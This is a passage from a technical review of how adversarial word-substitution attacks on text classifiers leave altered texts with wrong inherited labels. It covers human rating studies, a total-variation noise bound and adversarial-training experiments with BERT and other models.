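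Abuse understandably survives better, since the attackers altered only toxic comments, which often contain more than one insult. In one comment, BAE replaced "moron" with the meaningless "suke", and the classifier then judged the comment harmless, although it still referred to fools with no brains.

The rate of 52.4% on IMDb is harder to reconcile with the 82% to 93% that Mozes and colleagues found for automatic attacks. The two groups treated undecided texts differently. Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly 3, the middle of the scale. Asthana and colleagues used the median of five ratings and, in datasets with only a positive and a negative class, counted a median of 3 as a lost label. Counting undecided texts as lost labels gives a lower rate than leaving them out, and a median of five whole numbers is more likely than an average to be exactly 3.

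The ratings themselves also seem to have been noisy. Several of the twelve attacks misspell words instead of replacing them, and "the acting is amateirish" is plainly still a complaint, so these attacks should keep nearly all labels. Yet over all datasets, even the best attack seemed to keep only 73.9% of labels, and the worst kept 61.1%. The headline figures don't include a rate for unaltered texts, so they can't be adjusted for noise the way the short-review figures were above. The sentiment figures are best read as a lower limit on how many labels survive.

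### What the 90% counts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test set for language models by applying 14 attack methods to five standard tasks, including sentiment classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They report that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. That figure combines both problems, so it is not the share of examples with wrong labels.

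Automatic filters removed most of the rejected examples before any reader saw them. Wang and colleagues attacked three models and dropped every text that did not fool all three. They also dropped texts from word-substitution attacks in which more than 15% of the words had changed. In a 19-word review phrase, this limit rules out three or more replacements, and TextFooler makes about three in a short review. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples. Trained crowd workers then labelled the rest, five to each example. Of these, 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of the five agreed, and 20% to 30% failed because the label had changed. Using the middle of each range, 30% of the examples reach the workers and 40% of those pass, so 12% remain and 88% are rejected, which accounts for the "around 90%".

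The relevant figure for inherited labels is therefore 20% to 30%, close to the 22% estimated for short reviews. The match is partly luck. The first filter probably raised the share of texts whose class had really changed, because such texts are likely to "fool" all three models at once. Some of the attacks also rearranged whole sentences instead of replacing words.

Examples that readers disagreed on are also a problem for training, since a one-hot label doesn't record the disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For the sentiment texts, kappa averaged 0.26 before the filtering and 0.52 after.

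### Changed meaning with the same label

The most alarming figure comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 replacements as word pairs without context and another 100 in 11-word fragments with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A replacement counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

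| Attack | Average rating, bare word pair | Average rating, in context | Acceptable in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS loses more than a point when readers can see the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of the synonyms it substitutes match the wrong sense of the original word.

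An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call the result valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. They estimate the share of valid texts with

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that replace exactly *i* words, *q* is the share of single replacements that raters accept, and *N* is the largest number of replacements the attack may make. With TextFooler's *q* of 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid. With two replacements the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Weighted by how many words TextFooler really replaces, the result is around 4%. It is slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is where the statement that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve semantics comes from.

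Multiplying the chances is only exact if the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they are not, and argue that the true share of valid texts is even lower, partly because readers who see several changes at once are less willing to accept them. But the share could also be higher, because some texts may contain more words that have good synonyms. If the acceptance rate were 44% in half of the texts and 4% in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but the chance that three replacements are all acceptable would be 4.3% instead of 1.4%.

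Neither correction would make the figure a rate of wrong labels, because the raters never chose a class. They judged 11-word fragments, and a single replacement that they found slightly off made the whole text invalid. In a film review from the collection by Asthana and colleagues, a genetic attack changed "Part comedy, part drama" to "Portions comedy, part theatrical" and "neither" to "nor", along with several other words. The review still ends by saying that the film leaves the viewer "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", so the label "negative" is correct even though the text is invalid by the rule of Hauser and colleagues. BAE changed only one word of the same review, "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", which reversed the verdict. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise found no link between the number of replaced words and the share of readers who chose the inherited label, although texts with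 more replacements kept less of their meaning.

TextFooler comes first in both studies, followed by PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. But by the formula, at most about 4% of TextFooler's texts kept their meaning, while readers gave the inherited label to 85.9% of the short reviews it altered. Ratings of meaning can therefore help a developer choose between attacks, but they greatly overstate the number of wrong labels.

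Ratings of meaning depend heavily on how the question is worded. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people asked whether two long documents are similar will not bother with the details, so they highlighted the changed words. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of altered instructions to large language models, asked five volunteers the broader question of whether 100 altered prompts meant the same as the originals. They accepted at least 85%. The study used attacks tuned to preserve meaning, so the question was not the only difference between the two studies. A prompt also has no class label that could become wrong.

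Some studies instead test whether readers think a text has been altered, which is even weaker evidence about its label. Participants in the study of short reviews judged 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals to be computer-altered. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reprints a TextFooler text in which a film's "paper thin supporting characters" have become "paper lean favours qualities". Seven of ten judges thought that a computer had altered it, but the review is still negative.

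### GPT-4o as the reader

Recent work often replaces some of the human readers with a large language model. *LBA*, for example, reports a "consistency rate", the share of altered texts that GPT-4o gives the same label the dataset gave the original. This rate compares only labels and doesn't measure whether the meaning changed. The paper also reports GPT-4o's accuracy on the unaltered texts. The altered texts came from LBA and four earlier attacks of the same type on a BERT classifier.

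| Dataset | Average words | GPT-4o correct on originals | Consistency rate, LBA | Consistency rate, all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 20 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 60.6–66.2% |
| AG News (four topics) | 43 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 73.2–87.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 92.0–94.7% |
| IMDb film reviews | 215 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 61.0–91.9% |

Applying the two-class formula to these figures gives an estimated 30% to 37% of labels changed for the short film reviews and 4% to 7% for the Yelp reviews. So attacks newer than most of those in the human studies still change the class of about a third of short reviews, and longer texts again seem less likely to change class. The one exception on IMDb is HLA, an older attack that uses a genetic search. It kept only 61% of the labels there, while the other four attacks kept 89% or more. HLA replaced 23% of the words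 in those reviews, compared with 4% for LBA. But the share of words replaced cannot be the whole explanation, because HLA replaced 34% of the words in the Yelp reviews and kept 92.6% of the labels.

The results for news confirm that a text can lose much of its meaning but keep its topic. GPT-4o rated only 15.5% of LBA's altered news texts as fully understandable, yet it put 87.4% of all the altered texts in their original class, almost the same share as for unaltered news.

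*LBA* also had ten volunteers label texts that each attack had made from 50 film reviews per dataset. They chose the original label in 62.8% to 70.4% of cases for the short reviews, depending on the attack, and in 64.4% to 90.6% for IMDb. These figures are close to GPT-4o's, and in both datasets volunteers again chose the original label most often for LBA's texts and least often for HLA's. The volunteers' texts differed slightly from GPT-4o's because the attacks had been allowed more queries to the classifier.

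The agreement with people matters because altered texts can also mislead a language model. In the same paper, attacks with at most 50 queries changed a GPT-4o model's answers on 71.7% of the short reviews. The texts in the consistency test were aimed at BERT, but some of them will have misled GPT-4o too, and each such mistake counts as a changed label. A consistency rate alone therefore tends to make label changes look more common than they are.

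## Why copied labels amount to label noise

The estimate that about 22% of inherited labels on short reviews are wrong treats every label as either right or wrong. That does not suit a text like "the acting is tolerable", which some readers would call positive and others negative. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, NeurIPS 2022) gives a definition that covers such texts. The paper is about image classifiers, but the core of its argument does not depend on images. Altering an input changes the probability that each class is the true one, and the gap between these probabilities and the copied label is label noise, even if every original label was correct.

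### Measuring the gap

Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an input x as a random variable Y with a probability for each class. For a film review, P(Y = negative | x) can stand for the share of careful readers who would call it negative. With Ỹ for the assigned label, the label noise of a set D with N examples is

$$p_e(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\tilde{y}_i \neq y_i)$$

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any group of classes J, and it equals half the sum of the differences for the single classes:

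$$\|P-Q\|_{TV} = \max_{J}\,|P(J)-Q(J)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}|P(j)-Q(j)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either one. If 95% of readers find "the acting is good" positive and 55% find "the acting is tolerable" positive, the distance is 0.40. With more classes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose 90% of readers label a report as science, 8% as business and 2% as world news, and a word swap in the headline changes these shares to 55%, 40% and 5%. The differences are 35, 32 and 3 points, so the distance is 0.35.

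The bound that connects this distance to wrong labels holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$p_e(D) \ge \mathbb{E}_x\,\|P(\tilde{Y}\mid x)-P(Y\mid x)\|_{TV} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The "tolerable" review shows why the first term is there. Copying gives the new text the old text's label distribution, 95% positive and 5% negative, while its true distribution is 55% and 45%. Labels drawn from these two distributions can agree in at most 55 + 5 = 60 cases out of 100, however they are paired, so at least 40 of the copied labels are wrong. The average distance is therefore the lowest error rate that the two distributions allow.

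The subtracted term is needed because a small set may happen to contain fewer errors than expected. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. If 10,000 altered texts have an average distance of 0.22, then with 95% probability at least 20.6% of their labels are wrong. For 500 altered texts, the term is 0.061 and the lower bound falls to 15.9%. Both corrections are smaller than the uncertainty in the 22% itself, which could be 14% if awkward wording made readers less accurate.

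### Texts that have only become ambiguous

An altered text can add label noise without changing class. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a training set contains many copies of one input whose true class is certain. An attack alters the copies so that the true class stays the same with probability 1 − η, and the other classes share the remaining η equally. The total variation distance between the true label distributions before and after the attack is η, so about a share η of the copied labels is wrong. Even a slight shift of η = 0.1 amounts to at least 10% wrong labels, because it affects every example.

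Suppose a word swap turns a plainly positive review into one that 60% of readers call positive and 40% call negative, and a training set holds 1,000 copies of the changed review. If a different reader labelled each copy, about 400 would be labelled negative. Copying the old label makes all 1,000 positive, so by this definition about 400 labels are wrong, although nobody could say which ones. The definition of a label-changing example covers only texts that most readers put in a different class, so counting those examples misses this part of the noise, because most readers still call the review positive.

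The definition also justifies the earlier step of counting a text as half a wrong label when both labels have become equally likely, since its distance is 0.5.

In the example, the cross-entropy loss on 600 positive and 400 negative labels is lowest when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 60%, which matches the readers' judgments. On 1,000 positive labels, it is lowest at 100%.

However, the same example shows that noise in this sense need not cause memorisation. All the copies have the same label, so a classifier can fit them with one simple rule instead of memorising exceptions. Memorisation becomes likely only if the wrong labels conflict with the rest of the training set. This often happens in text. For example, a training set may contain an altered review that praises "enthusiastic" acting but is labelled "negative", along with ordinary positive reviews that use the word.

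### Noise in a mixed training set

The bound is about a set of altered inputs. Dong and colleagues train on altered images alone, whereas developers who use adversarial data augmentation keep the original texts and add the altered ones. If the originals are correctly labelled, a share r of the altered texts is wrong, and there are *a* altered texts per original, the noise in the whole set is

$$p = \frac{a\,r}{1+a}$$

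With one altered text per original and r = 0.22, 11% of the labels are wrong. For example, 10,000 reviews and 10,000 altered versions make a set of 20,000 with 2,200 wrong labels. Yoo and Qi add altered texts equal to only 20% of the training set, which lowers the share to 3.7%. The choice of attack affects this share even more.

| Attack | Wrong labels among altered short reviews | One altered text per original | One altered text per five originals |
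|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 43% | 21.5% | 7.2% |
| PWWS | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| TextFooler | 4% | 2% | 0.7% |
| All nine attacks | 22% | 11% | 3.7% |

The calculation assumes, as Dong and colleagues do, that the original labels contain no errors. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.2% of unaltered reviews, and the estimates above treat these disagreements as reader mistakes. If the readers' answers are instead the true distribution, the assigned labels differ from it by 11.2 points on the originals and 28.1 points on the altered texts. An evenly mixed set then has 19.7% noise, of which substitution adds 8.5 points. Substitution therefore adds roughly 8 to 11 points of noise to an evenly mixed set of short reviews, depending on how much one trusts the readers.

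These labels affect training out of proportion to their 11% share. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 99% on every text has a loss of 0.01 on each correctly labelled text and 4.6 on each wrongly labelled one. If 11% of the labels are wrong, those texts account for 98% of the total training loss. Once a classifier is nearly perfect, almost all of the remaining pressure on its weights comes from the wrong labels.

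### Why noise should grow with the size of the change

Dong and colleagues go on to derive how much the true distribution must shift. They begin with an ideal attacker who knows the true class probabilities and moves the input a distance ε in the direction in which the probability of the original class falls fastest. With D′ for the altered set, their main theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ,

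$$p_e(D') \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label on the unaltered inputs. L limits how fast that probability can change between nearby inputs, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability near the input.

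Data quality matters because the effect of a tiny step depends on the slope of the true class probability. Where that probability is 100%, it is at its peak, so the slope is zero and the step changes it very little. An ambiguous picture has a lower probability, and the same step changes it more. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the first term to a third.

The theorem's lower bound on the noise is a term proportional to the radius ε minus a term proportional to ε². The bound therefore rises with ε only up to ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M), and it falls to zero at twice that radius. The actual noise may well keep rising, since it can exceed the bound.

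The assumptions are hard to meet even for pictures. The curvature must be above zero in every direction in which the pixels can change. But many changes, such as a slightly different shade of sky behind a ship, do not affect the class. A single direction of that kind makes the smallest curvature, σ_m, zero, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem cannot give a percentage for a real dataset, so it is best read as describing a mechanism.

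A real attacker has only a trained classifier to work against. To account for this, Dong and colleagues argue that the true distribution must shift by at least as much as the classifier's output does, minus the classifier's errors on the original and altered inputs. They then prove that these errors are small for an adversarially trained classifier if enough training images lie close together. But with 50,000 images, ten classes and δ = 0.05, keeping just one of the error terms below 0.1 would require all the images to fall into fewer than 30 groups of near neighbours. Widening the groups would reduce their number but enlarge another error term.

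### Experiments on images

The experiments are stronger evidence than this second theorem. In one test, Dong and colleagues took 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image once with an attack on a separately trained robust network and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set for 1,000 passes, with no attacks during training. The network overfitted markedly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, but not when it was trained on the same number of unaltered images.

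Altering the images is not enough to cause overfitting. When Dong and colleagues used random noise instead of an attack, at a strength of 80 out of 255 levels, chosen to make the test error comparable, the network did not overfit. Their explanation is that random noise leaves a picture's true label distribution unchanged, while an attack pushes the picture towards another class. They assumed this without checking it with human viewers, and noise that strong might also make some pictures harder to classify. The comparison also changes only the images, not the labels. Attacks differ from random noise in other ways, notably by targeting the patterns that networks rely on, so the result is consistent with the label-noise account but does not rule out other explanations. Their relabelling method comes closer to a direct test because it changes the labels of the altered images.

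In a test that followed the theorem, adversarial training on 5,000 images led to severe overfitting at large perturbation radii and none at small ones. In a second test, overfitting also disappeared when training used only high-quality images, with quality measured by the average confidence of ten adversarially trained networks in the correct class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) confirmed the result for the radius on CIFAR-10. It compared perturbation limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels and found the most severe robust overfitting at the larger ones. It lists label noise as one of several proposed explanations.

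Dong and colleagues also ran adversarial training for much longer than usual. A large network's error under attack fell, rose (the usual robust overfitting) and then fell again after about 1,000 passes through the training data. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, and a small network's error fell throughout. Researchers had seen such a second descent in ordinary training, often only after putting many wrong labels into the training set. The resemblance suggests that adversarial training has wrong labels too, but the curves could be similar for different reasons.

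*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers one such reason. Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 networks with six robust training methods, using ten random starting points for each, and compared the 60 networks at their best point. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images under attack and correctly classified another 21,899. With a much larger type of network, the number of images that every network misclassified fell to 1,559. Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not faulty and that the smaller networks cannot represent the features needed to identify them robustly.

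In their mathematical model every label is correct, yet a network given confident labels for images it cannot learn memorises random background patterns and performs worse on new images under attack. Uncertain labels for those images prevent this. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without any wrong labels, at least in theory. Softer labels should help under either account, so the success of a relabelling method does not show which one is right. The quality experiment has the same weakness, because images on which ten robust networks are confident may be unambiguous, but they are also easy to learn.

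The effect of label errors also depends on whether they stay fixed, because a network gains nothing from memorising a label that will be different next time. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave wrong labels to randomly chosen images during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a new random choice each time. At rates of up to 30%, more wrong labels improved robust accuracy at the end of training and reduced robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to averaging several networks trained on different sets of labels.

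In adversarial data augmentation, a wrong label inherited by an altered text stays attached to that text throughout training. Even when developers generate new altered texts before each pass, they label every version of a negative review "negative", whatever it now means. The 11% of labels that are wrong in an evenly mixed set are therefore likely to do more harm than the same share of randomly redrawn errors.

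The distribution of errors over examples may also matter. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), another study of image classifiers, cites evidence that human annotators' mistakes create less vulnerability to attack than mistakes spread uniformly over the classes. The example with η assumes a uniform spread. Word substitution concentrates the errors on texts in which a decisive word has changed, a pattern the image results do not cover.

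### Which steps hold for words

The first half of the argument applies unchanged to text. Attacks copy the label by design, and readers label the altered texts differently. The bound based on total variation distance requires only two probability distributions over a list of classes. It does not depend on how far the altered input is from the original, or on whether the input is pixels or words. The total variation distance is also easier to estimate for text, since researchers can show people the altered version. Nobody did this for the images in the experiments above.

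The part of the theorem about the radius does not carry over to text, because it depends on slope and curvature, which are undefined for words because words do not change gradually. Making a pixel slightly brighter shifts a picture's class probabilities slightly. But there is no half-way point between "amateurish" and "enthusiastic", and replacing the first with the second can take the probability of "negative" from nearly 100% to nearly zero in one step.

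Small edits that reverse a label are easy to write. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make such edits to test examples. One example pairs a claim about whether pupils should wear school uniforms with the argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions, labelled "against". Replacing "worn" with "banned" in the claim changes the label to "for". In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), paid editors changed film reviews to reverse their labels, in one case by turning "not all of the story makes full sense" into "some of the story makes sense".

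Gardner and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a text as everything within a distance ε of it, but they leave the distance function open and rely on expert judgement. They call their examples almost the opposite of adversarial ones, because the true label is supposed to change. A word substitution that accidentally reverses a review's sentiment produces the same kind of example but keeps the old label, which is now wrong.

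Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between label changes and the number of replaced words, which is the obvious substitute for a radius. An attack may need only one swap if the new word reverses the sentiment, while an attack that uses harmless paraphrases may need five. Texts with few replacements may therefore include many of the reversals, so limiting the number of replaced words is unlikely to be enough to keep wrong labels out.

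High data quality also does not protect texts in the way the theorem suggests. Small changes to a picture that everyone recognises have little effect, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of an equally clear sentence such as "the acting is amateurish". Texts that repeat their evidence, as long IMDb reviews do, are better protected.

The theorem's last step, from the classifier's output to the truth, fails for a different reason. It requires the classifier's probabilities to be close to the true ones, but word-substitution attacks usually target a classifier without adversarial training. When "unskilled" makes such a classifier predict "positive", its output has shifted a lot even though the true distribution has barely changed. Subtracting the classifier's errors then leaves a lower limit of zero, which is correct but useless. Measuring how much noise an attack creates therefore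 requires readers' answers.

Embedding-space perturbations come closest to the theorem's setting, since the vectors can change by any small amount. Barham and Feizi note that the standard method shifts every word vector in a text at once, which may make reversing the true label more likely, and they propose a sparser variant. But readers cannot judge a shifted vector, so its true label distribution is hard to define. Asking them about the nearest real words would measure the label of a different input.

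## What wrongly labelled examples do to accuracy on ordinary text

In most published experiments, training on altered texts that keep their original labels has changed accuracy on ordinary text by three percentage points or less. Accuracy has risen in some cases, although wrong labels would be expected to lower it. Nearly all of these experiments used BERT or its close relative RoBERTa.

### Training with and without a label filter

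Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, came closest to testing the question directly. Their attack, PLAT, replaces short phrases instead of single words, and a filter discards replacements that are more typical of another class than of the text's own. To find out whether the filter preserves labels, they ran the attack on Yelp reviews with and without it. They then trained classifiers on the altered reviews with the old labels and tested them on ordinary reviews, expecting fewer wrong labels to give higher accuracy.

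A classifier trained only on altered texts reached 87.3% accuracy without the filter and 88.8% with it, a difference of 1.5 points. When the training set also included the original texts, accuracy was 88.6% without the filter and 89.2% with it, a difference of 0.6 points. Label noise would produce this pattern, because adding the original texts dilutes the wrong labels.

The evidence is still weak. Lei and colleagues report one accuracy for each classifier and no repeated runs, so a gap of 0.6 points could well be due to chance. The filter also changes the texts as well as the labels. It favours phrases typical of the text's class, so the filtered reviews may be better training material simply because they resemble the test reviews more closely.

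The filtered labels were also still noisy. Lei and colleagues asked six people about each of 100 altered Yelp reviews, and on average 77.1% of the answers were that the review had kept its original sentiment, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, two rival attacks. Nobody rated the unfiltered PLAT texts, so it is unknown how many wrong labels the filter removed. The experiment therefore compares a noisy training set with one that was presumably noisier.

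In one altered review, PLAT changed "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". The classifier labelled this negative, but the original label, "positive", is still correct, so training on the text could teach the classifier the idiom. CLARE changed the same sentence to "I hate this place" but left the praise for the burgers and the owner, so readers might disagree about whether that review is still positive.

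### Two sources of replacement words, one training method

Yoo and Qi's comparison is just as informative, although they designed it for a different purpose. They trained classifiers with the adversarial training method described earlier, which adds altered texts equal to 20% of the training set to the ordinary data before each later pass. One version, A2T, takes replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings and requires high word similarity. The other, A2T-MLM, uses words that BERT predicts for a hidden position and does not check word similarity. Both versions check part of speech and sentence similarity, and both may replace at most 10% of a text's words.

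The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. Each figure comes from three training runs. The SNLI task is to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Training texts | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 20,000 | +0.52 | −0.92 | +0.31 | −0.55 |
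| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 8,500 | +0.21 | −1.60 | +0.51 | −1.03 |
| Yelp reviews | 30,000 | +0.34 | −0.49 | +0.19 | −0.42 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 550,000 | −0.13 | −2.42 | −0.40 | −3.00 |

Training on texts with close synonyms swapped in raised clean accuracy slightly on all three review datasets, while training with words predicted by BERT (A2T-MLM) lowered it on every dataset. Yoo and Qi blame replacements that change the meaning. This explanation fits the earlier evidence on BAE, which also takes its replacements from BERT's predictions and had the highest estimated share of changed labels. But Yoo and Qi did not have people label the A2T-MLM texts, and the two versions of the attack also differ in fluency and in how often they succeed.

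The study's control used about the same number of new training texts, made by translating the originals into German and back and by a second automatic rewriting method. BERT's clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training on all four datasets, so adding reworded texts does not by itself explain BERT's losses under A2T-MLM. The control is less conclusive for RoBERTa, because the second rewriting method lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points on Rotten Tomatoes.

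Accuracy fell further when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts. With A2T-MLM, the BERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost 5.3 points on such texts, and the one trained on Yelp lost 3.3. A2T, which substitutes close synonyms, raised this cross-domain accuracy in six of eight cases but lowered it by 2.2 points for the Rotten Tomatoes classifier.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* makes a similar comparison between TextFooler and the stricter TextFooler-Adj. Its authors attacked the 9,595 training texts of a film-review dataset, added the successful altered texts to the training set and fine-tuned BERT for ten passes, with five random seeds. Adding the 7,382 texts from TextFooler lowered test accuracy slightly, while adding the 825 from TextFooler-Adj raised it slightly. The authors conclude that neither set had a strong effect.

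Label quality is only one difference here, because TextFooler also contributed nine times as many texts. If about 4% of TextFooler's labels are wrong, as the short-review survey suggests, its 7,382 altered texts contain about 295 errors. That is only 1.7% of the combined training set, so a large drop in accuracy would have been surprising.

### Results that seem to show no harm

In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used accuracy on unaltered text to test whether altered texts still matched their labels. Their attack inserts and deletes words as well as replacing them. They altered the training texts of four datasets, added the results to the originals with the old labels, and fine-tuned BERT again. Accuracy on unaltered text went from 96.8% to 96.4% on Yelp, from 90.4% to 91.2% on IMDb, from 90.0% to 90.1% on SNLI and from 85.1% to 84.7%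 on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the old labels were still correct for most of the altered texts, because accuracy would otherwise have dropped drastically.

That conclusion is probably right, but it does not mean that few labels were wrong. In the same paper, three human judges compared altered texts with their originals and found that the class stayed the same for 85% of IMDb texts and 77% of MNLI texts. If each training text gained one altered version, about 7.5% of the labels in the IMDb mixture and 11.5% in the MNLI mixture were wrong. Some of these cases will be ordinary disagreement between readers, so the true shares may be lower. The experiment is still better evidence that BERT can tolerate a moderate number of wrong labels than that the labels were correct.

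Hauser and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text with a method that doesn't search for substitutions that fool the classifier. During training, their program picks the 40% of a text's words that matter most to the classifier and replaces each with a random neighbour in the counter-fitted embeddings, favouring less similar ones. It then adds the new text to the batch with the original label. For comparison, they also trained on TextFooler texts collected once in advance, and on attack texts generated afresh during training.

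| Training method | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57 | 84.99 | 97.31 | 90.47 |
| Random neighbours | 94.82 | 52.37 | 97.10 | 29.79 |
| TextFooler texts, collected once | 94.26 | 56.20 | 96.65 | 95.12 |
| Attack texts, made during training | 92.83 | 34.54 | 95.94 | 59.52 |

Random neighbours changed clean accuracy by a quarter of a point or less and greatly reduced TextFooler's success. Both kinds of texts from real attacks lowered clean accuracy more, by up to 1.7 points on news and 1.4 on Yelp. This may be partly because the attack search favours reversals. Many randomly drawn words are poor substitutes, but fewer are likely to reverse the class. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, since the random-neighbour classifiers trained for 12 passes and those with collected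 TextFooler texts for only two. Hauser and colleagues also stopped the last method early on Yelp because it took too long.

### Why ordinary test sets show so little

The experiments disagree less when compared with the general effect of wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped the sentiment labels of some Yelp training reviews, then fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on the data. These generative language models are small and old by current standards, but they are the same kind of model as today's chatbots. The table gives their accuracy on unaltered reviews with correct labels.

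| Model | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points. With 30% flipped, Qwen2 lost almost 13 points, and with 40% flipped, the three models lost between 9 and 37 points. Llama-2 scored highest with 30% of the labels flipped. The flipped labels are very unlikely to have helped, so individual figures in the table are uncertain by a point or more.

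If the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to the noise, the table suggests a loss of 0.3 to 2 points at 11% noise, the earlier estimate for a set of short reviews that is half originals and half altered texts. At 3.7% noise, the estimate for one altered text per five originals, as in Yoo and Qi's method, the expected loss is 0.1 to 0.7 points. Most measured effects on reviews are about this size. Many are too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, which may be why some studies report a small gain and others a small loss.

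Classifiers tolerate random label errors because the correct label is still the most common one among similar examples. If 20% of the labels on similar positive reviews are wrong, the classifier that fits the data best still predicts "positive", but with less confidence. Clean accuracy depends only on the predicted label, so the lower confidence doesn't affect it.

Clumsy wording without wrong labels seems a poor explanation for losses of one to three points. In the same experiments, the researchers put typing errors into about 10% of the words of some training reviews, and grammatical errors such as "is" for "are" into others. Neither kind of error changed sentiment accuracy by as much as half a point, though texts altered by word substitution contain stranger faults than these.

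Random flips probably understate the harm from inherited errors, though. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding by Dawei Zhu and colleagues that BERT is robust to artificial label errors but does much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the text. Errors from word substitution also depend on the text, since they are concentrated in examples containing the words that attacks insert.

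The replacement words are often rare. In the AG News training set, Hauser and colleagues found that the typical word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times, while its replacement occurred 18 times. On Yelp the figures were 4,240 and 19. The replacements also tended to be characteristic of other classes. On AG News, 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in the text's own class, compared with 25% of the replacements.

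Suppose a rare word of praise occurs 18 times in the original training set, always in positive reviews, and an attack puts it into 50 negative reviews that keep their old label. The classifier is then likely to treat the word as a sign of a bad review, because 50 of the 68 texts containing it are labelled "negative". This false association barely changes clean accuracy, because the word is about as rare in an ordinary test set as it was in the original training set.

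BERT-Attack is an exception, since its typical replacement word occurred 344 times on AG News and 3,398 times on Yelp. If a classifier learns to associate such common words with the wrong label, the effect should show up more often in ordinary tests. But the original texts also contain many correctly labelled examples of these words, which make the wrong association harder to learn.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Among the review datasets in Yoo and Qi's results, accuracy fell most on the smallest, Rotten Tomatoes, as one would expect if more correct examples give better protection. But its reviews are also the shortest, and attacks change the class of short reviews most often, so size may not be the cause. Accuracy fell even more on SNLI, which has by far the most training texts. Its sentences are short, and changing one word can turn a statement that follows from another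 into one that does not.

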